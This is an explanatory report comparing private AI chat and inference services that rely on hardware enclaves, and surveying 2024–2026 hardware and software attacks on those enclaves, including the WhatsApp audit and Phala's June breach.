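Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, built Confer as a private alternative to ChatGPT. Goodin's *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (2026) reports that Confer's models and server software are all open source, and that users can verify cryptographically that the service is running them. The user's device creates and keeps the key that encrypts the conversations, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*. Confer does this with passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a device and used instead of a password. Storyboard18's *Moxie Marlinspike launches privacy first alternative to ChatGPT* reports that passkeys work best on phones and recent Macs, but people on Windows or Linux can use a password manager.

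The model needs readable text, so Confer processes the prompt inside an enclave. It is less clear which models run there. In its article *Confer*, heise online found no definitive answer and guessed that the service uses open models such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Storyboard18 mentions several open-weight models without naming them. This uncertainty makes it hard to judge the quality of the answers in advance, but it doesn't make Confer less private.

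Tinfoil's chat page checks the enclave's attestation automatically. Tinfoil (2025) publishes every release of its software in Sigstore, a public transparency log backed by the Linux Foundation. Code in the user's browser examines the hardware's attestation, looks up the log entry and compares the fingerprint in each. According to an earlier post by Tinfoil (2025), the code will not use the enclave if the fingerprints differ.

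The chat page still has the weakness of any website that supplies its own checking code. Developers can avoid this by building the checks into their own programs. Tinfoil publishes a package that verifies the enclave and encrypts each request for it.

Tinfoil still lists freshness checks, which stop an attacker from reusing an old attestation, as a beta feature while it introduces a new version of its attestation system. Release pinning, which lets an app require a particular version of the server software, is also in beta.

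### NEAR AI and Phala

NEAR AI launched a chat app and an API in December 2025. TechIntelPro's *NEAR AI Launches Privacy First AI Cloud Private Chat* reports that both use Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential GPUs, and that the chat app offers open-source models. In its documentation, NEAR AI promises privacy for "TEE-hosted models", so API users should check that their model is one of these.

Until recently, users verified NEAR AI's enclaves mainly through NEAR AI itself. The company now also sends the evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's independent verifier, so users no longer have to rely on NEAR AI to vouch for its own machines, though somebody still has to review its code. Tinfoil's check already ran in the user's browser, so NEAR AI overgeneralizes when it says that verification ran mainly through the operator at every confidential computing provider.

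Phala sells an API whose gateway runs in an enclave. According to Phala's *Private Inference*, the user's encrypted connection ends inside that enclave, not at a load balancer outside it. Before sending a prompt, Phala's client library sends the gateway a fresh random number and checks the signed reply on the developer's machine. Developers can also give the library a list of software versions they accept.

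The gateway then passes the prompt to a model, which may run at another company. Phala's *Inférence privée* lists Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode, Fortanix and others as partners. A prompt sent this way is readable in both the gateway's enclave and the model's, so a serious flaw in either could expose it. Phala gives the user a signed receipt and a reference to the attested connection with the company that ran the model.

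Phala also advertises that developers can switch a program written for OpenAI's API to its service by changing only the web address. But OpenAI's standard library checks only the ordinary web certificate, and the receipt arrives after the prompt has been sent. The model still runs in an enclave, but the developer has only Phala's assurance of that when sending the prompt.

Many of Phala's customers arrive through OpenRouter, the gateway that removed three providers after the Dragos study. Phala reports 41.6 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, in a figure dated 25 October 2026. OpenRouter can read prompts it forwards in the ordinary way, so Phala's attested hardware protects these customers from Phala's staff but not from OpenRouter or an intruder there.

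### Venice and Brave

Venice is a chat app and API that relies on partners for its enclaves. In its standard mode, the browser keeps the conversation history and Venice's servers don't store it. NEAR AI explains in its account of the partnership that the machine running the model can still read the current conversation, but not the user's history or identity.

In March 2026 Venice added two modes that use enclaves at NEAR AI and Phala, according to AI Productivity's *Venice AI Now Offers End-to-End Encrypted Inference via Hardware Enclaves*. TEE mode runs the model in an enclave. E2EE (end-to-end encryption) mode also encrypts the prompt on the user's device so that only the enclave can decrypt it. Venice's *TEE E2EE Models* promises this added protection only for E2EE mode, so E2EE mode is the one for someone who doesn't want Venice to be able to read the text.

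API users have to supply their own software for E2EE mode. Venice tells developers to confirm that the model supports the mode, create a temporary key pair, and check that the attestation is valid, contains the right random number and shows that debug mode is off. They should also compare the measurements with a published fingerprint.

Both modes switch off web search and memory because those features need access to the prompt outside the enclave, according to *Venice AI private inference*, an anonymous set of notes on a video. The source is weak, but the explanation is plausible.

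Privacy Guides' *Brave Announces Verifiable and Transparent TEE Support in Leo* (2025) reports that Brave began offering an enclave option in its assistant, Leo, on 20 November 2025. It was available in Nightly, the browser's test version, for one model, DeepSeek V3.1, running at NEAR AI. Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* explains that Brave checks NEAR AI's attestation and then shows the user a green label. The user has to trust Brave's check, but NEAR AI, which runs the enclave, can't give itself the label. Brave called this the first stage of the project.

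### The six services compared

These services change their models often. The table shows models that Phala listed for itself and its partners in October 2026, and the models that Brave offered at launch.

| Service | Models | Where the prompt becomes readable | Who checks the attestation | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confer | Several open-weight models, names unclear | Confer's enclave | Users with technical skill can check the server's code | Server software and models |
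| Tinfoil | Include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Tinfoil's enclave | Tinfoil's code in the browser, or a developer's own program | Server software and verifier |
| NEAR AI | Include GLM 5.3 Flash | NEAR AI's enclave | NEAR AI and Intel; users can also check the evidence | Server software |
| Phala | Its own Kev 4B; partners' models include GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 27B | The gateway's enclave, then the model's | Phala's client library, if the developer uses it | dstack, its enclave software |
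| Venice, E2EE mode | Vary; users must check each model for support | An enclave at NEAR AI or Phala | For the API, the developer's software | dstack, which its partners use, and sample client code |
| Brave Leo | DeepSeek V3.1 in November 2025 | NEAR AI's enclave | Brave | NEAR AI's server software |

Tinfoil is the easiest of the six for a non-technical person to use safely, because its page runs the check by default and blocks the chat if it fails. Phala's library gives developers similar protection and the option to approve each software version. Security also depends on more than the design, since NEAR AI, Phala and Venice have all had security failures in the software around their enclaves.

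### How good are the models?

Nearly all the models on these services are open-weight, because anyone may run such models in an enclave without asking the owner. They have improved quickly. On an index of model capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in score was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

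*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag between open-weight and closed models in months, by matching each of 324 open models with the first closed model that scored as well on the same tests. The scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, for example, roughly equalled GPT-5.4 and came out 3.4 months later. Among the models that set a new record for open weights, the lag has ranged from 2.2 months to almost ten. It peaked around December 2024 and has since shrunk to roughly two to three and a half months.

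The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The analysis used only about 110 results and predates the newest models, so it is better evidence that public tests understate the gap than of how much they understate it today.

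The services also don't necessarily run the best open-weight model. Several entries on Phala's list are "Flash" versions, a name developers usually give to smaller, faster models. Qwen3.8 27B is small enough to run on a good home computer, where it needs no enclave.

For everyday use, a lag of three or four months hardly matters. A model that matches the best closed ones of late summer can explain a blood test, improve a letter or summarise a contract. The difference is more likely to show in long, difficult jobs, such as reworking a large program without supervision. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and its writer still pays for them. Its article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automated work, and that closed labs will pull ahead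 in some areas by training on feedback from their users. A service that can't read its customers' conversations gives up much of that feedback.

### OpenAI's Private Inference

People who need the strongest models have to wait for the models' owners to put them in enclaves. OpenAI has begun to do so for businesses. At its developer conference on 29 September 2026, it announced Private Intelligence. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) summarised this as safety checks without stored content and a private way to run the model. The second part is called Private Inference. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a small group of customers had started testing it.

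OpenAI has said little about how its private inference product works. Its product page describes a combination of confidential computing and strict, verifiable controls that isolate customers' data while the model runs, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026). *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) adds that OpenAI calls the protected machines "attested confidential environments" and offers the feature as a preview in its API. The product is in alpha, an early test stage, and interested companies can register through a form.

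When the test began, OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the customers' names, a release date or a price, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026). The missing design matters most because customers can't judge whether the service is "verifiable" until they know which chips OpenAI uses, whether it publishes fingerprints of its code in a log that it can't quietly edit, and who may read that code.

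The other half of Private Intelligence is Private Safety Processing, an automated review for misuse. OpenAI says its staff normally see only the type and severity of an alert.

OpenAI has not promised Private Inference to individuals. Shekar, the employee running the test, called it a first step towards private intelligence for everyone and said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential computing capacity, IT之家 reports. OpenAI's job advert *Software Engineer Private Computing San Francisco* is for engineers to build private inference and storage for ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices. It gives the team's goal as keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI". These plans may change, and people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts still have only OpenAI's promises about who reads their chats.

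凤凰网 compares Private Inference with EFS, a set of safeguards that Anthropic announced for businesses in September. EFS stores a company's data in the company's own cloud account, under its own keys, and sends the company any warnings from automatic monitoring. 凤凰网 treats both products as making the provider unable to look at customers' data, so that customers need not rely on a promise. That overstates EFS as described, which gives the customer control over stored data but does not by itself prevent Anthropic from reading a prompt while Claude is working on it.

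### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere, the Canadian AI company, has published much more about its business service, Model Vault, which gives each customer dedicated machines that Cohere manages. The encrypted version runs the model in a confidential virtual machine with an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode. Customers pay by the hour for each GPU, according to Cohere's *Model Vault*. This pricing suits a company with steady traffic better than a person who asks a few questions a day.

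A customer's requests to an encrypted vault must pass through the Cohere OHTTP proxy, a small program that runs on the customer's side. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* describes how the proxy checks the vault's attestation, encrypts the request and refuses to connect if the check fails. Developers therefore can't skip the check by accident, as they can with Phala's shortcut. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Intel Trust Authority examines the attestation evidence and confirms that the encryption key belongs to the enclave.

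Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* lists the parties that the design shuts out, including Cohere's operators and support staff, the cloud provider and the Kubernetes control plane. Customers have reason to ask how Cohere shuts out the control plane, since Kubernetes administrators can often get inside a confidential virtual machine. Cohere acknowledges that side channels remain a risk.

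Cohere's example also shows that a company can offer attestation while keeping its model closed. The customer needs to know what the software around the model does with the prompt, and the company can let auditors examine that software without releasing the model's parameters.

### Why a model's owner might agree or refuse

OpenAI and Cohere operate the services that run their own models, so they can adopt enclaves without giving a rival the parameters, but they can no longer read the prompts. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk from OpenAI, Tetali describes a conflict between providers, who have to prevent misuse and investigate failures, and customers, who want assurances about who can see their data. Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support both aims. Even so, an engineer who can't read the prompt that caused a bad answer will find the fault harder to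 trace.

The owner also loses conversations that it might have used for training, which may help explain why OpenAI started with businesses. Faisal notes that OpenAI already doesn't train on business customers' data, but does use ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. It would therefore lose more training data if it offered everyone the same protection.

Still, an enclave can win customers such as hospitals, banks and law firms, which have often been unable to send their records to an outside AI company. An owner may also want an enclave for its own protection. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that the same hardware helps guard a model's parameters. An enclave that keeps no data also leaves its owner with less to hand over in a case like the one over ChatGPT conversations.

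NVIDIA has published a design for customers who want the model on their own premises. The model's owner delivers it encrypted and keeps control of the parameters and source code. The customer decides what data goes in, where the answers go and what the system may record. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the software that enforces this division to a third party, so the owner and the customer both have to trust that company's work.

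This arrangement is the riskiest for the model's owner, because the customer has the machine in its own building and enclaves are weakest against someone who can tamper with the hardware. Stolen parameters would let the thief run the model indefinitely, whereas a stolen prompt harms one customer. An owner might reasonably accept that risk for an older model but not for its newest.

Red Hat and Tinfoil are publicly developing their system for closed models. If a version of it made model owners comfortable with running their models on machines operated by others, a service like Tinfoil could offer a closed model to anyone with an account. The project is still experimental, and the owner of a leading model would have to agree to take part.

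## Attacks on the chips themselves

All these services rely on hardware that is meant to stay secure even against the company that owns it. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly defeated that protection with cheap equipment, and in 2026 several teams did so with software alone. They attacked their own machines and test systems, but their results affect how much users can trust an attestation.

### Why the machine's owner is the hardest opponent

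An intruder on the network can attack only through software, but someone with physical access to the server can also open the case, swap parts and attach instruments to the wires. The easiest target is the main processor's memory, which sits on separate modules plugged into the motherboard. An interposer, a small circuit board placed between a module and its slot, can record or change the data that passes through.

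The processor encrypts this data, but on server chips the same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose a program stores the binary digits of a secret key, one after another, at a single address, and 0 always becomes 58 while 1 always becomes 13. Someone who sees 58, 13, 13, 58 without knowing which value stands for which digit can still tell that the digits are either 0110 or 1001.

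*TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because the encryption changed with every write. But it could protect only a small amount of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that Intel dropped the changing encryption to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Server chips also lack a guarantee called freshness, so the processor can't detect when the data it reads back is an old copy.

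### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat models, the lists of attacks that their products should withstand. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave this exclusion as its reason for planning no fix for one such attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's earlier position that these attacks are out of scope.

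The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects this defence. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he concedes that the attacks require physical access, but says "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." The chip makers answer that they never promised this protection. They designed server enclaves for data centres, where the operator is responsible for keeping attackers away from the machines.

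The technical documents support the chip makers, but customers often hear a broader promise. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises exaggerated claims by large and small companies. Schneier is right in the case of a user who fears the operator, because the operator has the easiest access to the hardware.

Companies sometimes fix attacks that their threat models exclude. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a physical attack on its security processor, the small processor that manages enclaves, although it considered the attack out of scope (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). AMD also excludes some attacks that need no physical access. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a tool that lets a host track which parts of memory an Intel enclave uses. AMD calls the techniques known and out of scope, and advises developers to write programs whose timing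 doesn't depend on secrets.

### From BadRAM to DDRop

BadRAM, disclosed in late 2024, broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment, as SecurityWeek reports. The attacker changed a memory module so that it reported twice its real size. Two addresses then led to the same place in memory, which let the attacker bypass the processor's access rules. A check at startup can detect such duplicates.

Some of the same researchers evaded that check in autumn 2025 with Battering RAM, an interposer that creates the duplicates after the machine has started. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros. Battering RAM exposed data protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, but only on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which credits the team, offers no fix.

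Another team disclosed WireTap on 30 September 2025. Its interposer also works on DDR4 memory but only records traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves. In under 45 minutes, the team extracted a key that signs SGX attestations. It then used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain project, and received a central secret.

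TEE.fail followed in October and extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. An earlier study had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. Estimates of the time needed range from three to fifteen minutes.

The team extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own check rated as fully up to date, and could use it to forge attestations for both SGX and TDX. It also took signing keys from a program running inside an AMD enclave, despite a newer AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software but not from an interposer on the wires.

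TEE.fail also affects Nvidia's attestation, although the attack reads the main processor's memory and not the GPU's. The evidence that a confidential virtual machine is connected to a GPU comes from the virtual machine itself, so a fake virtual machine can present a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. Chuang and colleagues used this to run a chatbot's software unprotected while still passing Nvidia's check. The chatbot relied on dstack, the component shared by NEAR AI, Phala and Venice.

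In September 2026 researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that uses an interposer to make some writes to memory disappear. Because the memory encryption does not check freshness, the processor accepts the old data as current. The attack works on DDR5 with Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It runs with the memory at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. An attacker needs one short visit to install the interposer and can do the rest through software. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) lists $159 of parts for each device, not counting design or assembly.

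On TDX, the team switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in readable form. It also started its own virtual machine with altered software and made it report the fingerprint of an approved program. Intel's chip then signed the false report, so the team didn't have to steal a key. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first interposer attack to alter an up-to-date TDX system as well as read from it.

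TDX has an optional stronger mode that blocks the attack on other customers' virtual machines, but attackers can still forge reports about their own virtual machines. The mode therefore does little to protect someone using a chatbot, since a dishonest operator would be the one starting the altered virtual machine.

All five attacks need control of the server's software as well as physical access.

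| Attack | Target | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and keys used by a program in an AMD enclave |
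| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, readable memory and false attestations |

### Attacks that need only software

A cloud company's administrators can change the software that surrounds an enclave, even if the data center is physically secure. Several attacks published in 2026 require only control of that software, and the best documented ones target AMD processors.

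In January, the German research centre CISPA announced StackWarp, a vulnerability in five generations of AMD processors. Theobald (2026) writes in *StackWarp* that under certain conditions an attacker could manipulate data and take control of a virtual machine. The cause was a hidden processor setting that the hypervisor should not have been able to change. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* that it has released fixes.

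In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) misdirected traffic inside the processor as it started up. The security processor then failed to set up the protections and did not detect the failure. This let the team read and change a victim's memory and forge attestations. AMD has issued a fix for this flaw too.

Mior, made public in November, exploits a separate flaw in the same start-up process. It lets the host leave unprotected part of the table that records who owns each piece of memory. The team could then read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts, as The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports. The attack also gave a malicious virtual machine the fingerprint of a harmless one.

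XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, but the attack requires a device such as a graphics card, which AI servers have anyway. The attacker must also control the server's BIOS, the software that starts the machine. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so the attack is within its scope. The researchers tested one recent processor and think the two previous generations may also be vulnerable.

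Skyfall, disclosed in the same week, exploits data left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack can expose the state of a confidential virtual machine. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, but only after changing the victim's operating system to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to step through the program. That is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence than Mior's that such a theft is practical.

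The longest-lasting damage may come from an attack on Milan, the first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. AMD makes the signing key for each firmware version by repeatedly hashing a root secret in the chip, with more hashes for older versions. A hash can't be reversed, so the key for version 4 doesn't reveal the key for version 5, but anyone with the root secret can calculate the key for every version.

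Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026) extracted that secret without physical access. They loaded old, vulnerable firmware and found that AMD had protected the secret against reading but not properly against writing. They could then forge attestations for any firmware version, including the newest. An app that enforces a minimum version therefore can't rely on the version reported for a Milan processor, even if the app reads it from AMD's certificate.

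AMD's expert told the researchers that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw the company had already disclosed. AMD responded to that flaw, which dates from 2021, by letting users reject old firmware. But an attacker with the root secret can make old firmware look new, so AMD's response doesn't address the problem. A cautious service should not use Milan processors, and a cautious app should refuse them.

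The number of attacks on AMD chips doesn't show that Intel's are safer. Researchers may have spent more time on AMD's start-up process, and the TDXRay tool shows that software can observe some of what an Intel enclave does.

### Why a stolen signing key is worse than an opened machine

An attacker who opens one machine can read the prompts that pass through it while the attack lasts, but an attacker with a signing key can use that key on any computer, even one without an enclave. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that this lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading people's data.

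A dishonest operator with such a key can copy an approved program's fingerprint from the public log, add the random number that the user's app sent and a public key of the operator's own, and sign the result. For the GPU, the operator supplies a genuine report from another computer. The app's checks all pass, so it encrypts the prompt with the operator's public key. In one demonstration, TEE.fail put nonsense in place of the fingerprint, and the report still passed Intel's signature check at the highest level of trust. An app that compared fingerprints would have rejected that report, but a forger can insert the right fingerprint just as easily.

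Someone who steals the key still has to receive the prompts. An outsider would need to divert people's traffic, whereas a dishonest operator already receives it. The stolen key also doesn't decrypt prompts recorded earlier, because enclaves encrypt those with different keys.

### What updates and revocation can repair

Firmware updates can fix most of the software flaws, but they reach servers slowly. AMD's first fixes for Mior and Skyfall are dated 12 August 2026. According to The Hacker News, AMD planned to send server makers broader updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Server makers then have to release their own versions, and each operator has to install them.

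Updates can't fix the weak memory encryption because it is built into the processor. Intel has told researchers that it can't change the encryption with new microcode, the low-level instructions that a chip maker can update. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. A lasting solution needs new processors with stronger encryption, but nobody has yet shown how to protect a terabyte of memory this way without a large loss of speed.

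Revocation can't help until the chip maker learns that a key has been stolen. TEE.fail took its key from a machine with the latest updates, so users relying on Intel's ordinary check would have had no warning. Revocation also can't stop DDRop's false reports until somebody identifies the machine, because the chip that signs them is genuine and still has its key.

### Tying an enclave to a known place

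The remaining remedies try to keep attackers away from the hardware. The strictest is a list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings. An app that uses the list rejects all other processors, so attackers can't use a key from a server of their own. Apple keeps such a list for its machines at Google, and Meta added similar controls after the WhatsApp audit. The user has to trust whoever writes the list and whoever guards the listed machines.

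Blockchain projects had the strongest reason to resist such lists, since many wanted to let anyone with a valid attestation join. The Ritual employee's essay found that every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had extra admission controls or added them. This is good evidence that people who depend on attestation no longer consider it enough by itself.

An operator can also sign a statement that a certain processor is in its building. The large cloud companies differ in what they provide:

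- **Microsoft** adds its own signature, which shows that a machine is in its cloud. But outsiders can't confirm that the layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's system matches its published source code.
- **Google** had no such signature for ordinary confidential virtual machines when the essay appeared, though it was reportedly working on one. An attestation from its data centre therefore looked the same as one from a basement.
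- **Amazon** signs the attestations of its Nitro system, but Nitro lacks the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's enclaves and so doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

Intel has published Platform Ownership Endorsement, a standard way for any operator to sign such statements. It would let smaller hosting companies vouch for their machines as the large ones do. Resetting a processor would give it a new identity, so old endorsements would no longer apply. The tools were not yet available when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

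Proof of Cloud is an alliance that records which processors are in which data centres, without relying on the operator's signature. Phala is among the companies behind it. After TEE.fail, the blockchain projects Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced that they would take part. The alliance's plan has three levels. At the first, people visit a site and confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. The second would add cryptographic evidence that links the enclave to a security chip in the cloud company's server, an approach from the paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025). The third would add continuous monitoring of machines.

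Only the first level was working when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, and the public couldn't yet search the register. A visit shows where a machine was that day, but not whether a technician tampered with it the following week. Checking every processor by hand would also be slow for a large service. The scheme still makes fraud harder, because a dishonest operator would have to deceive the witnesses or persuade them to lie.

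A signature or a witness can establish where a machine is, but the user must still trust the people who work there. Only new hardware could remove that need. According to the essay, research into open chip designs that would destroy their keys if someone tried to extract them will probably take years.

### A guarded data centre or an unknown rack

A large data centre makes a physical attack much harder. Google, for example, uses armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An outsider would have to get past all of these, and an insider would risk being seen by colleagues or cameras. These obstacles account for almost all the difficulty, because the equipment for the attack costs less than a phone.

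Renting from a large cloud company also separates the people who can profit from those who can physically access the machines. A chatbot company may want its users' prompts, but its staff can't enter Google's data centre to fit an interposer. Google's staff might be able to, but they would risk the reputation of a far larger business for one customer's data. The user still relies on a company's conduct, but exposing the prompts would usually require two companies to fail or cooperate. The software attacks are an exception because the cloud company controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, so the user should also want recent processors and quickly installed updates.

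The risk from government pressure is harder to judge. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access among the ways an attacker could reach a server. The essay goes further and suggests that the US government could obtain keys from chip makers through national security letters, which are secret demands for records, but it acknowledges that this is speculative. There were more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, but a demand for records is different from an order to tamper with a server, so that number is weak evidence of how often such orders are given. Text that a government might seek is safest at home, because a data centre's guards won't prevent tampering if its owner obeys an order to allow it.

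An unknown operator may control the software, own the hardware and also want the prompts. The sellers that Dragos found collecting requests over home internet connections were in that position. If one of them had offered a model in an enclave, a $159 device could have been enough to make a recording program pass as an approved one. Attestation still helps against outside hackers if the operator is honest, but it adds little protection against a dishonest one.

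Before sending anything sensitive, a user should therefore find out who owns the building as well as who runs the service. Ideally, the service names a data centre with an endorsement that the app checks automatically. Without an endorsement, the user must rely on a promise, which is more credible when the cloud company is large and separate from the AI service. If the service won't say where its machines are, the user should treat its enclave as no stronger than a promise not to look at the data.

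## Mistakes in the software in and around the enclave

Researchers carried out the chip attacks on their own machines. The people who broke into private AI services in 2026 found easier ways in, such as a missing password and a server left in developer mode, while the processors worked as designed. An attacker can often exploit such mistakes over the internet, without entering a data centre.

### The WhatsApp audit

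Trail of Bits published its audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing in April 2026. It found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. It did not fix the other eight, which were minor, and explained why in an appendix to the audit. Four of the findings are useful to anyone judging another service.

**Unmeasured settings.** WhatsApp's enclave loaded some configuration files after the hardware had taken the fingerprint. These files held environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts, and one of these settings makes a program load extra code. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to copy every message to another server, and the phone would still have received the approved fingerprint.

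Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols in these settings, and rejects settings known to be dangerous. This filter works only if the developers thought of every dangerous setting. Measuring the files would avoid that problem, but then every change to a setting would change the fingerprint. Trail of Bits accepts either approach, as long as developers treat anything they don't measure as hostile.

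**Unmeasured hardware tables.** The host tells a virtual machine what hardware is available through lists called ACPI tables. WhatsApp's attestation did not cover these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device with access to any part of the memory. The virtual machine would have granted the device that access at startup, and the host could have used it to take messages or encryption keys. Meta wrote its own bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, to check the tables' signatures. Tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

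WhatsApp's app relied on the patch level that AMD's firmware reported, which an attacker could falsify. The app now reads the patch level from AMD's certificate and rejects anything below a minimum hard-coded in the app.

**Attestations that an attacker could replay.** Someone who steals the keys to one TLS connection can normally read only that connection. Because WhatsApp's attestations contained no fresh random number, the thief could have kept reusing an old attestation to run a fake server. Meta now includes the random number that the phone generates for each TLS connection. Trail of Bits recommends going further by attesting to a value calculated from the whole opening exchange between phone and server.

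The auditors think negative testing would have exposed many of the flaws. In negative testing, testers feed a system malicious input or make its parts misbehave, whereas ordinary tests mostly show that a system works when nobody is attacking it. Trail of Bits also expects other enclave services to have similar flaws. That is plausible, since Meta has more engineers than any of the smaller companies selling private inference and still needed an outside firm to find the flaws in its own service.

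### A verifier that accepted forgeries

An enclave gives no protection if the software that checks its attestation can't recognise a forgery. Phala's dcap-qvl, an open-source library for checking attestations from Intel's processors, had this flaw. On an Intel server, a program called the quoting enclave signs the attestations. The library downloaded a description of the genuine quoting enclave, but it didn't check the signature on that description or whether the program that had signed the attestation matched the description. An attacker could therefore have supplied a false description and signed an attestation with their own program.

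Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (2026), a database entry published on 26 January, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected every service that used the library to check SGX or TDX attestations, until version 0.3.9 fixed it.

Rahul Saxena of the security company Bluethroat Labs reported the flaw along with six other findings, which Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) describes. In one, the software flagged processors with outdated or revoked security firmware but left it to each developer to reject them. A developer who checked only the overall result, "valid", could have sent secrets to a processor with known vulnerabilities. In another, Phala's Trust Center displayed a GPU's attestation without checking it against Nvidia's certificates.

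Phala fixed the flaws it accepted and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. That is only mildly reassuring, because the library also runs on other people's computers, where Phala wouldn't see a forged attestation succeed. The notice also gave dstack users conflicting instructions, telling them in one place to upgrade and in another that they needed to take no action.

Phala declined to change dstack's method of attesting a certificate's key rather than each connection, which it called a design tradeoff. A thief with the key could reuse the attestation, but Phala argued that the thief would first have to extract the key from inside a running enclave, and that the right response would then be to revoke the software's fingerprint.

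Trail of Bits had warned about the same scenario at WhatsApp. Phala's answer works only if somebody notices the theft, and revoking the fingerprint also blocks every legitimate machine running that version. Phala's own client library for inference does request a fresh attestation.

### Phala's breach in June

Besides selling inference, Phala rents confidential virtual machines to developers, who manage them through an API. The API is supposed to let customers change only their own machines. According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), several API functions looked up a machine by its ID and changed it without checking who owned it.

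One of these functions replaced the pre-launch script, which runs inside the virtual machine with full administrator rights before the customer's own programs start. The script can read the customer's decrypted secrets, such as passwords and API keys. On 31 May and 1 June, an attacker replaced the script on about 100 machines with one that copied those secrets to an outside server. Saving the new script restarted the machine, so the script ran immediately. The hardware shielded the attacker's script from the host, as it would have shielded the owner's script.

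The attacker collected machine IDs from a public list and other open sources. Some IDs appear in attestation data, which has to be public for outsiders to check it. The faulty functions in effect accepted an ID as a password, which Phala had never intended.

An AI coding assistant had helped write the most damaging function. The code passed Phala's tests because it changed the right machine, and no test checked whether it could also change somebody else's. Human reviewers also missed the problem. The attacker sent only three to five requests a minute to avoid attention, and Phala's monitoring raised no alarm. A customer reported something odd about 16 hours after the first unauthorised change. Phala fixed the functions within an hour of the report, with about one line of code in each.

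Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), published the same day, stated that the script "may have accessed" secrets. The post-mortem five days later told affected customers to assume that the attacker had their secrets. It also credited the customer who raised the alarm and listed Phala's mistakes. By then, Phala had reversed the changes and banned the attacker's accounts. It also added an automatic test that rejects any new function lacking the ownership check. Phala was still planning live alerts for suspicious access.

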